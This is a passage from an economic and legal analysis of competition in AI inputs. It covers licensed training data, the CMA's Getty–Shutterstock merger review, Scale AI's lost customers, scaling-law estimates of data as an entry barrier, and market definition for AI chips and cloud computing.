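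Whether one licensed archive can replace another depends largely on what the developer wants it for. A developer that needs good prose can often use one newspaper as well as another, and would switch if one publisher raised its price by 5%. But if its chatbot has to report last night's council meeting in Leeds, it needs a publisher that covered the meeting. New supply is possible, because many publishers and cultural institutions have never digitised their archives, and some languages have little text online. It would take longer to arrive than the "short term" in which the European Commission expects suppliers to switch.

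Training examples from experts are easier to replace in common fields than in rare ones. If a contractor raised its prices, a developer could switch to another, recruit experts directly or let a model grade the answers. A contractor that finds programmers can probably also find accountants, so an authority might put several professions in one market on the basis of supply-side substitution, as the Commission did with grades of steel. That argument fails for, say, specialists in a disease that only fifty doctors treat, because the contractor can easily redirect its software but can't increase the number of doctors.

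Practice environments consist mostly of software, so a developer's own engineers are a strong alternative to outside suppliers, and new firms can enter with a small team. An exact copy of a bank's internal systems, however, would require the bank's cooperation.

A developer with few users cannot readily buy records of other firms' conversations. It could pay testers to use its model, or start from collections of real chatbot conversations that researchers have published, but neither shows how its own customers will behave. To get more of this data, it realistically has to attract users, which is slow.

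Radsch argues that developers who use synthetic data still need the other kinds, because good synthetic data comes from a good model, and that model needed human data. She leaves out physics simulations and rule-based mathematics problems, where competition may work differently. She is right about where synthetic data comes from, but a newcomer that can use someone else's model does not need to own the original data. DeepSeek's licence for R1 lets others train models on R1's output, while OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use ChatGPT's output to build competing models. If human-written examples became 5% more expensive, many developers could use more synthetic ones for mathematics or code, where a program can check the answers. Switching would be harder in fields where only an expert can spot a mistake.

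### Data that nobody sells

Much of the most useful data is never sold. A video platform, for example, may train its own model on its users' uploads and forbid everyone else to do so. Whether to count those videos in the market is similar to the earlier question of whether to count a developer's own use of inference. But selling inference leaves a developer with fewer chips for its own chatbot, whereas a platform that sells copies of its videos still has the videos and instead gives up its lead over the buyer.

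Spare capacity is therefore not evidence that the platform would sell. An analyst would look for signs that it would, such as past licences, offers to developers or an internal estimate of what the data would fetch. Reddit used to let outsiders collect its users' posts fairly freely and now sells access to Google and OpenAI, so its posts are clearly in the market. If a platform has turned down every request, including generous ones, its data doesn't hold down the price other developers pay. The data still matters to the case because it lets the platform's own developer buy less data from others.

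### Could one buyer cut what it pays publishers?

For buyer power, the price test is whether a sole buyer of news archives could profitably pay 5% less. The formula is a mirror image of the one for sellers. Let b be the amount by which an archive is worth more to the buyer than it costs, as a share of the price. A price cut of X raises the buyer's gain on each archive from b to b + X. If publishers withdraw a share L of the archives, the buyer breaks even when

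(b + X)(1 − L) = b, which gives L = X / (X + b).

If each archive is worth 50% more than its price, a 5% cut pays unless publishers withdraw more than 9.1% of what they license.

Few publishers would stop licensing at first if the fee fell, because the articles already exist and refusing the lower fee would not reduce what they pay journalists. Publishers can sell subscriptions to human readers while also licensing their archives, so subscriptions are not an alternative outlet. The lowest fee a publisher would accept depends on how much a licence might harm its other income. If chatbots answer questions that used to bring readers to the newspaper's website, the fee must at least cover the lost advertising and subscriptions. In the longer run, lower fees could also mean fewer reporters, an effect that a test covering only this year's archives would miss.

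So a sole buyer could probably cut the fees it pays by well over 5%. Real publishers have several possible buyers, but this helps them less than it would help a farmer, who can respond to a poor offer for his wheat by selling it to someone else. A publisher can license the same archive to both OpenAI and Google, so if it rejects a poor offer from OpenAI, it just loses OpenAI's money. Buyers bid against each other only if the publisher offers exclusivity, or if each fears that its chatbot will look worse without the archive. Radsch found exclusive deals "extraordinarily rare".

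She describes other weaknesses in the publishers' position. Many publishers face few large buyers, and because contracts are confidential, a publisher cannot find out what others received. Site owners also worry that if they refuse to let Google use their pages for AI, they will rank lower in its search results. Licensing intermediaries can help by combining many small archives into one offer. But publishers who agreed on a common price among themselves would risk breaking the ban on cartels, unless a law exempted them.

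Courts have accepted markets defined around sellers of written work. In 2022 an American judge blocked Penguin Random House's purchase of Simon & Schuster because it would have reduced competition for the rights to expected bestsellers. The government had defined the market as books with advances of at least $250,000, whose authors depended most on the big publishers. A similar case about archives might define the market around large news publishers with frequently updated material, if developers could identify them and pay them less. That case would need evidence missing from the present record, above all what different developers paid for the same archive.

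### Getty and Shutterstock

In January 2025 Getty Images agreed to buy Shutterstock, in a deal that would have created a company worth more than £3 billion. Both firms license pictures to advertisers and publishers, and to AI developers as training data. The investigation of the deal is the fullest so far of a merger between suppliers of AI training data, although training data was not its main subject.

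Britain's CMA divided the pictures into editorial and stock content. Editorial content shows real events and people, such as a football match or a minister's resignation. Stock content is ready-made images for general use, such as a smiling family for an insurance advertisement. The CMA's first-stage decision, *Anticipated acquisition by Getty Images Holdings, Inc. of Shutterstock, Inc* (2025), found a realistic prospect of harm to competition in both. The CMA had seen no evidence that AI image generators could replace stock pictures for a significant part of demand, then or in the next few years.

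In its final report of May 2026, *Anticipated acquisition by Getty Images Holdings, Inc. of Shutterstock, Inc* (2026), the CMA upheld the concern about editorial pictures and dropped the one about stock. The second stage has a higher standard, because harm must be more likely than not, but the evidence on AI had also changed.

The stock merger looked alarming on the old evidence. The two firms had 60 to 70% of worldwide revenue from paid stock content, and Adobe had most of the rest. The CMA's published ranges imply that the merger would have raised the HHI by at least 1,600 points, and an increase of 100 can be enough for the American presumption of harm. An agency asked 496 customers for the CMA what they would have done if their supplier had been unavailable when they last needed a picture. The table shows the main answers, from the CMA's *Appendices* (2026).

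| Where the customer would have gone | Getty's customers | Shutterstock's customers |
|---|---|---|
| The other merging firm | 39% | 44% |
| Another brand of the same firm | 16% | 3% |
| Adobe | 12% | 15% |
| Canva | 7% | 8% |
| Making the picture in-house | 6% | 6% |
| A separate AI tool | 2% | 2% |

The price test uses diversion ratios like these. With a 5% price rise and a margin of only 10%, a group of similar products passes the test if a third of one product's lost sales would go to the others. Diversion between Getty and Shutterstock exceeds that, so the two firms alone might have formed a relevant market. The comparison is rough because the survey asked customers what they would do if they lost their supplier altogether, which the CMA likens to an infinite price rise, and people who would leave over a 5% rise may have different second choices.

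The CMA defined a much wider market, which covered paid stock content and AI-generated images worldwide but left out free pictures and in-house work. Judged by the survey alone, this looks odd, because 12 to 14% of customers would have turned to a free supplier and 6% to their own staff, compared with 2% to AI. But the CMA had other reasons to exclude free pictures. Large customers worried about the legal status and quality of these pictures, and the main free libraries belonged to firms that also sold paid ones.

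It included AI because of evidence that the survey question could not capture. A third of customers had obtained images from AI generators in the past year, and almost half of those who had generated images had done so in place of stock pictures. Competitors' documents and estimates suggested that AI had already replaced about 10% of stock use. A question about customers' last purchase misses the simple jobs for which they no longer buy stock photographs, so the 2% and 10% figures can both be right. Some customers also used AI to alter pictures they had already licensed, so they needed fewer new ones.

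The evidence had limits. Only 18% of those who generated images did so at least once a week. On one stock site, AI-made pictures were about 70% of the library but only 9 to 10% of downloads. The CMA gave weight to the expected growth in AI use. A quarter of surveyed customers expected to use AI considerably more within two years, and the CMA expected Adobe and Canva to gain from this because customers preferred their AI tools. None of the Getty customers surveyed had used Getty's own AI tools.

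The CMA included AI images in the market but left them out of its market shares, because it could not compare an AI company's revenue or downloads with a picture library's. The merging firms had proposed using web traffic instead, but that would have made OpenAI a larger source of stock pictures than either of them in 2023, which the CMA did not believe. Including AI images in the market therefore changed none of the figures in the case. The CMA accepted the stock merger because of a forecast about competition, which it could have made even if it had placed AI images just outside the market.

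Editorial pictures were different because a generated image of a goal in a match doesn't record what happened, and all the customers who answered the CMA's questions rated accuracy as important or very important. The CMA defined a market for editorial content in the UK, excluding social media and newspapers' own photographers. The merged firm would have had about half of this market or more. The main remaining rivals were the news agencies. Some of them sold pictures and text together, so the CMA had to calculate low and high estimates of their revenue.

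The CMA was willing to allow the merger if Shutterstock sold its whole editorial business. The companies had offered that sale at the end of the first stage, but the CMA was then still concerned about stock pictures, which the sale did not address. In the second stage they offered to sell only Shutterstock's two celebrity-picture agencies, which the CMA thought would not replace the lost competition. Getty ended the merger agreement when the editorial sale was at an advanced stage. The CMA's *Getty abandons Shutterstock merger plans* (2026) calls this a commercial choice and says that most of the savings the firms expected, $150 to 200 million a year, came from stock pictures and would have remained after the sale.

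### The training-data market that the CMA did not define

Training data was a side issue in the case. Getty and Shutterstock argued early on that a combined library would help them train their own AI better. Two other firms feared that the merger would put large datasets under one owner and make it harder for new AI developers to enter. The CMA considered these arguments within its analysis of stock pictures and did not define a separate market for training licences.

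AI developers told the CMA that Getty and Shutterstock were important suppliers, including for future training, but the CMA reports that the developers "did not express strong concerns" about the merger. AI licensing brought in material revenue, though it was small relative to Getty's total revenue. Evidence about the future of AI licensing was mixed. Many of Shutterstock's larger agreements, with companies such as Google, OpenAI and Meta, are perpetual, so those customers may have little reason to pay again for the same images.

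Perpetual licences may also explain why the developers were so unconcerned about the merger. A company that already has permanent rights to Shutterstock's library loses little if Getty buys it. A start-up that planned to train an image model next year would have faced one seller instead of two, but the CMA could consult fewer such firms because some do not exist yet.

A market for training licences might also have included different competitors. An advertiser can replace a stock photograph with a generated one, but the generator's developer needs pictures for training and, according to Radsch's argument, cannot rely only on those made by other models. Adobe competes hard for advertisers, but it is an alternative for a developer only if it licenses its library to rivals of its own image generator. The CMA's finding that AI protects competition in stock pictures therefore does not extend to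 training data, where the AI companies are the customers.

### Earlier mergers of data suppliers

Authorities were defining markets for data long before chatbots, usually narrowly. When Thomson bought Reuters in 2008, the US Department of Justice challenged the merger in three separate markets rather than a single one for financial information: companies' past accounts, analysts' earnings forecasts and archived research reports. A fund manager who needs forecasts cannot use old accounts instead. New suppliers would also have needed years of consistent records, since investors test their methods on past data.

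When CoreLogic bought DataQuick in 2014, both firms compiled property tax and sales records that American counties make public. The FTC nevertheless defined a national market for bulk records, in which it counted only three suppliers. A customer that wanted to value homes in every state could not combine regional files instead, and a new supplier would have had to collect current and historical records from thousands of counties. Public web text raises the same issue, because a cleaned, complete collection may lack close substitutes even if each page is free to access.

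Both remedies relied on the fact that data can be copied, though a copy restores competition only as long as someone keeps it up to date. Thomson had to sell copies of databases but could keep using the originals. CoreLogic had to license its records to RealtyTrac, which was to take DataQuick's place. In 2018 the FTC found that CoreLogic had failed to supply all the data it owed, and extended the arrangement by three years.

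These precedents suggest narrow markets where customers need a complete record of something, such as every house sale or every set of accounts. They are less helpful for general training text, because a model trained without one particular newspaper still learns to write. A developer of a legal or medical model is more like the fund manager.

### The customers who left Scale AI

Meta's investment in Scale AI was a recent test of how easily developers can switch suppliers of expert examples and feedback. Scale organised large numbers of people to write, label and grade training data for several competing developers. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of the company, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, went to work for Meta. Scale's prices and workforce did not change immediately, but its other customers had to consider whether a rival could learn what they were training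 their models to do.

Google, reportedly the largest of them, had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale that year, almost a quarter of Scale's 2024 revenue. Within days of the deal, press reports said Google was planning to leave. OpenAI confirmed it was ending its work with Scale, though it had begun reducing that work months earlier. Microsoft and xAI were also reportedly pulling back. In July Scale cut 14% of its staff.

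The work went to other contractors. Surge AI was reportedly already larger than Scale by revenue, and Turing, Mercor, Labelbox and Handshake all wanted the business. Handshake's chief executive said demand had tripled overnight. No leading developer publicly blamed a delayed model on the loss of Scale, and Google released Gemini 3 that November. Meta's own researchers were reportedly buying from Surge and Mercor too.

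This is good evidence that Scale was not a relevant market by itself. Large customers could replace it within months, partly because they already used several contractors and workers can sign up with another one. It is weaker evidence of how customers would respond to higher prices, because they switched to avoid a leak of their plans and might not have done so over a 5% price increase.

The episode also doesn't show that the market extends beyond contractors. If most of Scale's lost work went to its direct competitors, diversion within the group was high, and a single owner of all the contractors could probably have raised prices. To find out, an analyst would need to know how much of the work Google and OpenAI moved to their own staff or to models, and whether the other contractors raised prices after gaining Scale's customers.

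## Judging whether data is a barrier to entry

A barrier to entry is an obstacle that keeps new firms out of a market. Without one, even a developer with 70% of sales would lose customers to newcomers if it raised its prices. Firms can sometimes replace a source of data. Google and OpenAI, for example, could leave Scale AI because other contractors did similar work. A newcomer may find no replacement for a closed archive or for a rival's records of what millions of users asked, but it can still compete if its model is nearly as good without them.

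The most direct way to measure what a dataset contributes is an ablation. A developer trains two models that differ only in whether their training data included the dataset, then compares them on tasks customers pay for. Developers can use small ablations to decide which data to buy, and a competition authority could ask for the results. Few ablations of particular licensed archives have been published, but researchers have estimated formulas that relate the amount of text used in training to a model's quality.

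### What a scaling law predicts

The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues' *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). The team, at Google's DeepMind, trained more than 400 models on 5 to 500 billion tokens each and recorded their loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, averaged over a large sample of text, so a lower figure is better. The results roughly followed the equation

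L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

L is the loss after training, N is the number of model parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every next word. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited training data. The researchers estimated A, B, a and b from their results. The exponents a and b determine how quickly the benefit of more parameters or more text diminishes.

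Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which was four times as large and was trained with the same amount of computing power but on only 300 billion tokens.

With the published constants, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28, the data term for Chinchilla is 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28, or about 0.163. It rises to 0.168 with 10% less text and to 0.198 with half the text. Chinchilla's total loss under the formula is about 1.94, so the 10% cut raises the total by about 0.3% and the 50% cut raises it by 1.8%.

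In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original results from a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that Hoffmann's team had rounded b too much and that its fitting software had stopped too early. With their constants, the data term is less than half as large.

| Constants | Data term at 1.4 trillion tokens | With 10% less text | With half the text |
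|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.163 | 0.168 | 0.198 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 0.142 | 0.147 | 0.173 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.075 | 0.078 | 0.097 |

A court would struggle to interpret a loss of 0.022 or 0.035, but the formula can turn it into a cost. A developer with less text can reach the same loss by training a larger model, and the cost of running a model is roughly proportional to its size. With 10% less text than Chinchilla had, the model would need 11% more parameters on Besiroglu's constants, or 19% more on Hoffmann's published ones. If running costs are 40% of the price (a 60% margin), the developer's disadvantage is between 4 and 8% of the price, which is about the size of the price rise in the hypothetical monopolist test.

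A rival with half the text would need a model 2.4 to 4.9 times as large to catch up, and would pay higher running costs for as long as it sold the model. With less than 13% of the text using Besiroglu's constants, or 23% using Hoffmann's, it could not catch up with a model of any size. Diminishing returns therefore help a rival that lacks a little text much more than one that lacks most of it.

A single archive is usually a tiny part of a model's training data. Suppose a newspaper has published 5 million articles of 1,000 tokens each. Those 5 billion tokens would equal about 0.4% of Chinchilla's training text, and removing that much text would raise the model's loss by less than 0.01%. By this measure, hardly any publisher's archive could be a barrier to entry.

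In one comparison in *Skaling* (2026), a newer equation predicted the results of larger models with about two thirds less error than the Chinchilla formula, though it did only slightly better on the most distant predictions. The Chinchilla figures are therefore a rough guide to how returns diminish and can't reliably predict the loss of a current frontier model.

### What average loss leaves out

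The formula counts every token equally, regardless of subject. Suppose one token in 10,000 concerns Icelandic tax law, and a model's loss on those tokens doubles from 2 to 4. Its average loss rises by only 0.0002, but an accountant who needs it for Icelandic tax work would stop using it. For a case about a legal or medical archive, an ablation tested on legal or medical questions would be far more informative than the scaling law.

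The formula also gives last year's text the same weight as today's, although a chatbot that answers questions about the news needs current articles.

Loss before reinforcement learning also does not capture much of what makes a model useful, as Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They had about the same loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from bulk text, but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

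*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's products improved enormously over that time. A rival with no more web text than OpenAI had in 2023 could presumably have made similar progress if it had the later kinds of training data, such as expert examples and practice environments. Contractors sell many of these, but some skills depend on records that only one company holds.

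Text also varies in quality. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, using each year's published training methods. They tested the models on ten sets of fairly easy questions. Newer data reduced the computing power needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, while newer model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

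This result doesn't clearly support either side of the debate over barriers. It suggests that data matters more than model design, but the improvement came from datasets that anyone could download. A newcomer in 2025 started with far better free data than OpenAI had used for GPT-2. The experiment also used only about 1/58,000 of the computing power that DeepMind used for Gopher. Patel and Han think that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text as well as good.

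### Making a limited stock of text go further

In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. For comparison, Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the amount of text on the web grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power developers use for pretraining grows fourfold each year.

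Running out of public text would slow all developers and give no advantage to any that had only the public web. It would help firms with large private collections, unless their rivals could use their own data more efficiently.

One option is to train on the same text several times. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) explains that Hoffmann's formula cannot show how well this works, because it counts a trillion fresh tokens and 100 billion tokens read ten times as the same amount of data (D). An adjusted formula in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gave repeated text less weight, but assumed that more repetition never makes the model worse. Kim and colleagues found that with enough repetition, the model starts to memorise its training text and its loss on new text rises.

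The researchers looked for ways around this problem using only 200 million tokens of web text and assuming unlimited computing power. They prevented it by applying weight decay, a standard technique that discourages large parameter values, up to about 30 times more strongly than usual. They also used ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. The usual methods would need an estimated 5.17 times as much text to match the two techniques combined. In a separate test with mathematical text, an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens beat a model trained in the ordinary way on 73 billion.

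If this worked for frontier models, a newcomer with a fifth of the usual text could match a developer that used the older methods. But 200 million tokens is one 7,000th of what Chinchilla used, and the researchers got the figure of 5.17 by extrapolating to infinitely many, infinitely large models. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) notes that earlier work questioned whether ensembling is the best use of a limited computing budget.

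The leading developer can adopt a published method too. If the new methods made each token as useful as 5.17 tokens were before, for both firms, a newcomer with half as much text as the leader would still be behind. Using Hoffmann's published constants, the gap in loss between them would shrink from 0.035 to 0.022.

These methods let developers use computing power in place of data, which limits what the owner of an archive can charge. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) works out the cheapest way to train a model at different prices for data and computing. As data becomes more expensive, the developer does best to buy less of it, repeat it more often and train a smaller model, because a large one memorises a small dataset too easily. For the same reason, a newcomer with very little text could not make up for it with a larger model as easily as Hoffmann's formula suggests. Using more computing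 to make up for the missing data may also leave the newcomer short of chips.

Another option is synthetic text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), researchers trained about 400 small models on different mixtures of synthetic text and ordinary web pages. When the synthetic text was rephrased web pages, the best mixture was about 30% synthetic. For textbook-style material, the best share was often below 5%, though it rose with larger models and datasets. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reports that successful projects have typically kept the synthetic share below 20%, checked the text for errors and continued to use plenty of outside data.

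On this evidence, synthetic text can usefully supplement other training text but is a poor replacement for it. A developer that used 30% rephrased text could expand 700 billion tokens of other text to a trillion, a much smaller gain than Kim and colleagues' methods might offer. The models in these experiments had at most a billion parameters, and frontier developers may have found better methods since. The limits on synthetic text also apply only to pretraining, not to later training on tasks with checkable answers.

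A newcomer could also avoid disputed text. In 2025 the non-profit EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, and used it to train two models with 7 billion parameters each. These performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained with similar amounts of compute. This is good evidence that a developer can build a capable model without licensing any newspapers. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and nobody has shown that the same approach would produce a frontier model.

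### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

Frontier developers rarely reveal how well their pretraining is going. OpenAI did so in November 2026 with Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which gives the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code, which was kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that.

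A year of improvement at the earlier rate happens to equal the increase in loss from halving Chinchilla's training text, calculated with Besiroglu's constants. On that basis, a rival with half the data would have been a year behind OpenAI before 2026, but only about seven weeks behind at the later rate. The comparison is rough because Hoffmann's formula predicts loss on general text, while OpenAI measured loss on code.

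The acceleration matters for the debate over barriers because the public web cannot have grown seven times faster in 2026. If better methods were responsible, they helped far more than any realistic addition of public text would have. But OpenAI may also have used more computing power, more synthetic text or more code. Training on more code would lower the loss on a sample of code even with the same methods.

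In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once, with spare computing power to use. If this account is right, the sudden fall came partly from a backlog and may not continue. Mowshowitz adds that the code sample was small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have distorted the earlier part of the trend. He reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected OpenAI's measurement method produced the shape of the curve, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

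We therefore can't tell from OpenAI's figures whether methods are replacing data. But they suggest that an authority should be careful about treating a lead in data as permanent when progress can speed up sevenfold within a year. If secret methods caused the speedup, they could also become a barrier, because a newcomer would have to rediscover them or hire someone who knows them, while it can simply buy a copy of an archive.

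### When users supply the data

A feedback loop is harder for a competitor to overcome than a scale effect, though the two are easy to confuse. With a scale effect, a developer that has more data makes a better model, and a competitor can overcome this by buying a similar dataset. With a feedback loop, the better model also attracts more users, whose questions and corrections become new training data, which improves the model again. The leader's dataset therefore keeps growing while the newcomer tries to catch up.

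Whether a data feedback loop leads to dominance depends on its strength. Suppose a chatbot gains 100,000 users, and what it learns from them attracts another 50,000, who attract another 25,000, and so on. The additions shrink toward zero, and the chatbot ends up with 200,000 extra users, twice the original gain. If each new user attracts g more, and g is below 1, the total gain is 1/(1 − g) times the original. The leader keeps pulling away only if g is 1 or higher.

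Diminishing returns tend to reduce g. If conversations behaved like the text in Hoffmann's formula, doubling their number would cut the data term by only about a fifth. The loop may stay strong for longer with unusual requests. If one user in a million asks how to repair a particular kind of loom, a chatbot with 10 million users has ten examples to learn from, and a chatbot with a billion users has a thousand.

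Radsch thinks dominance is more likely when a product learns both across users and about each individual. A chatbot that learns from one person's correction can improve its answers for everyone. If it also remembers that a customer is vegetarian and that she writes to her landlord in Portuguese, she loses that personalization by leaving, however good the alternative is. Remembered preferences make switching harder even if they never improve the underlying model.

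She describes how such loops work and gives examples of firms that collect data in one service and use it in another, but does not measure how much the data improves their models. The wider evidence for a strong loop among general chatbots is weak. OpenAI had by far the most chatbot users from late 2022, and so presumably the most conversations to learn from, but competitors' models caught up. Anthropic did so despite having very few paying consumers. Business contracts often forbid developers to train on customers' requests, which would break the loop for many of the most valuable uses.

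An authority could look for a feedback loop by studying cases where a model gained users for reasons other than its quality, such as OpenAI's temporary price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna. It could use OpenAI's records to check how much of the extra traffic the company was allowed to use for training, and whether later models improved most on the tasks the new customers brought. If later models did not improve most on those tasks, the loop was probably weak.

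### Authorities and their critics

Competition authorities have mostly described data as a possible barrier. The *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (2024), from the European Commission, CMA, US Department of Justice and FTC, lists "data at scale" among the critical ingredients of a foundation model, along with chips, computing power and expertise. It warns that a few companies could exploit shortages of these inputs, and that firms with power in digital markets could use feedback effects to raise barriers to entry. It does not claim that any company has done either.

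The CMA had taken a similar view in its first report on foundation models in 2023. It found that most developers had relied on public text, but that competition might suffer if proprietary data became essential. France's competition authority went further in June 2024, counting the need for large amounts of data among the high barriers to entry in generative AI. It also said that large digital companies had better access to data through services such as YouTube. That October, Japan's Fair Trade Commission raised restricted access to data as one of the issues for discussion.

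*Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, by Abbott and Marar, is the most detailed reply. Both work at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that generally favours free markets. They argue that newcomers can raise money from investors, then crawl the web for data or buy it from owners who profit by selling to everyone. They note that GPT-4 was well ahead of its competitors in September 2023, but that by November 2024 seventeen AI laboratories had models that outperformed it.

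Seventeen other developers have matched GPT-4, which is strong evidence that the need for bulk text did not keep well-funded developers from building a model that good. Anthropic reached the frontier without a search engine or a social network, while Meta, with posts from billions of users, fell behind and returned only in October 2026. Data from a large platform therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a frontier model. However, Anthropic started in 2021, when far fewer websites blocked crawlers.

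Cost seems a smaller obstacle than Radsch's account implies, at least for the largest developers. She reports that Google and OpenAI each agreed to pay Reddit $60 million for its posts. That is far less than the billions a frontier developer spends on computing, though it could be prohibitive for a start-up. Abbott and Marar respond that capital requirements are no barrier where capital markets work well, but investors may hesitate if a newcomer can't tell in advance which data it will need or whether the owners will sell.

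Abbott and Marar also expect synthetic data to help meet the demand for large datasets. For pretraining, the small experiments support only a modest version of that claim. Their point that the right data matters more than the amount is more persuasive, but it can support either side, since the right data may have only one owner. Radsch similarly argues that this debate treats data as though it were all much the same.

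Abbott and Marar quote Manne and Auer of ICLE, who object to treating data feedback loops as a barrier to entry. Manne and Auer argue that firms use data to improve products and lower prices, so calling it a barrier is "tantamount to an argument that competition itself is a cognizable barrier to entry". The objection is sound when a developer leads because customers like its product and it learns from serving them. It does not apply if the developer keeps its lead by paying data owners to withhold data from rivals, or by using its control of another product to steer users to its chatbot.

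Abbott and Marar would count a cost of entry as a barrier only if consumers would be worse off with it than with an intervention to remove it. This definition combines two decisions that an authority should make separately, whether an obstacle exists and whether to remove it. A missing dataset could keep out a rival that customers would have welcomed, even if forcing the owner to share it would do more harm than good. Measuring the obstacle first helps an authority judge whether a remedy would do more good than harm.

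The economist George Stigler used a narrower definition, under which a barrier is a cost that newcomers must pay but established firms did not. Data may increasingly fit this definition. The leading developers crawled much of the web before sites began to charge or block them, while a newcomer may have to pay for recent pages. Some established developers have since paid for part of what they took. In 2025, for example, Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books. An authority could estimate the remaining difference by comparing the price of a given body of text today with what the leading developers paid for it, including settlements and legal costs.

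## Defining markets for chips and cloud computing

A new AI developer with enough data still needs computing power. Nvidia sells chips to cloud companies, which rent them to developers, so an analyst starts with separate candidate markets for chips and for cloud computing.

### Chips for training and chips for inference

Most developers use graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that can do many calculations at once. To train a frontier model, a developer links thousands of them with a fast network and runs them together for weeks. Inference is less demanding because a few servers can answer many requests. A customer that needs only inference can therefore consider simpler chips that would be useless for training.

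In June 2025, Japan's Fair Trade Commission expected the leading GPU maker to stay ahead in training, partly because of the software that developers use, but it saw new entrants and stronger competition in inference. The OECD's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) summarises the Commission's findings and those of other authorities.

Chips for training and inference may belong to one market even if competition is stronger in inference, because customers use the same GPUs for both. Suppose a sole seller of GPUs makes half its sales to each group, and a 5% price rise would lose it 16% of inference sales but only 2% of training sales, or 9% overall. At a margin of 75%, close to the gross margin Nvidia has reported in recent years, the rise would be unprofitable if the seller lost more than 6.3% of its sales, the critical loss. The alternatives available to inference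 customers would therefore protect training customers too. But if the seller could charge more for training alone, perhaps by raising the price of large linked systems, it would lose only 2% of those sales, and chips for training would be a separate market.

Reinforcement learning makes training and inference harder to separate, because the model's repeated attempts at each task are inference. An analyst could ask developers how often they move chips between the two uses, and whether they would run reinforcement learning on cheaper chips if GPUs became more expensive.

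### Chips that Google and Amazon design

Nvidia had 90% of the GPU market in 2023, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), and the think tank cep puts Nvidia's share of GPUs for AI at up to 92%. Shares of GPU sales exclude Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips, which are not GPUs. If Nvidia supplied 90 of every 100 units of GPU capacity and other AI chips added 50 comparable units, Nvidia's share of the wider market would be 60%.

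Whether those 50 units belong in the market depends on who can get them. TPUs that Google keeps for itself are not an alternative for other developers, but TPUs that it sells to companies for their own data centres compete directly with Nvidia's chips.

Rented TPUs compete less directly with Nvidia's chips. Suppose Nvidia raises its prices by 5%, chips make up 60% of a cloud company's costs, and the cloud company passes on the whole increase. Renting an Nvidia chip then becomes 3% more expensive. If some developers rent TPUs or Trainium chips instead, the cloud company will buy fewer chips from Nvidia. The analyst needs to know how many developers would switch in response to a 3% increase, which is probably fewer than would switch in response to a 5% increase.

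Anthropic shows that a frontier developer can use all three kinds of chip. It trains models on Amazon's chips, and in October 2025 it agreed to use up to a million of Google's TPUs. This is good evidence that the chips can do similar work, but weaker evidence that developers would switch between them if prices changed. A developer short of computing power may rent every suitable chip it can find, and so use several kinds without comparing their prices.

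### The cost of changing software

Nvidia also provides CUDA, a set of programming tools for its GPUs. The campaign group ARTICLE 19 (2024) and its allies told the European Commission that code written in CUDA runs only on Nvidia's chips, and that this makes it harder for other chip makers to compete. Many developers work in more general tools, such as PyTorch, that support several makers' chips. If these developers switch chips, they have less code to rewrite, but they still have to test their models and tune them to the new hardware.

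Large customers can spread the cost of adapting their software over far more chips. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on Nvidia's chips and would have to spend $80 million once to adapt its software to an equally good alternative. A lasting 5% price rise would cost it $50 million a year, so it would recover the cost of switching in less than two years. A university laboratory that spends $2 million a year would save only $100,000 a year by switching. If adapting its software cost $1 million, it would need ten years to recover the money, and the chips would be obsolete by then.

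The large developer's threat to leave protects the laboratory only if Nvidia charges both the same price. If Nvidia gives its largest customers discounts, smaller customers with a lot of CUDA code might form a separate market.

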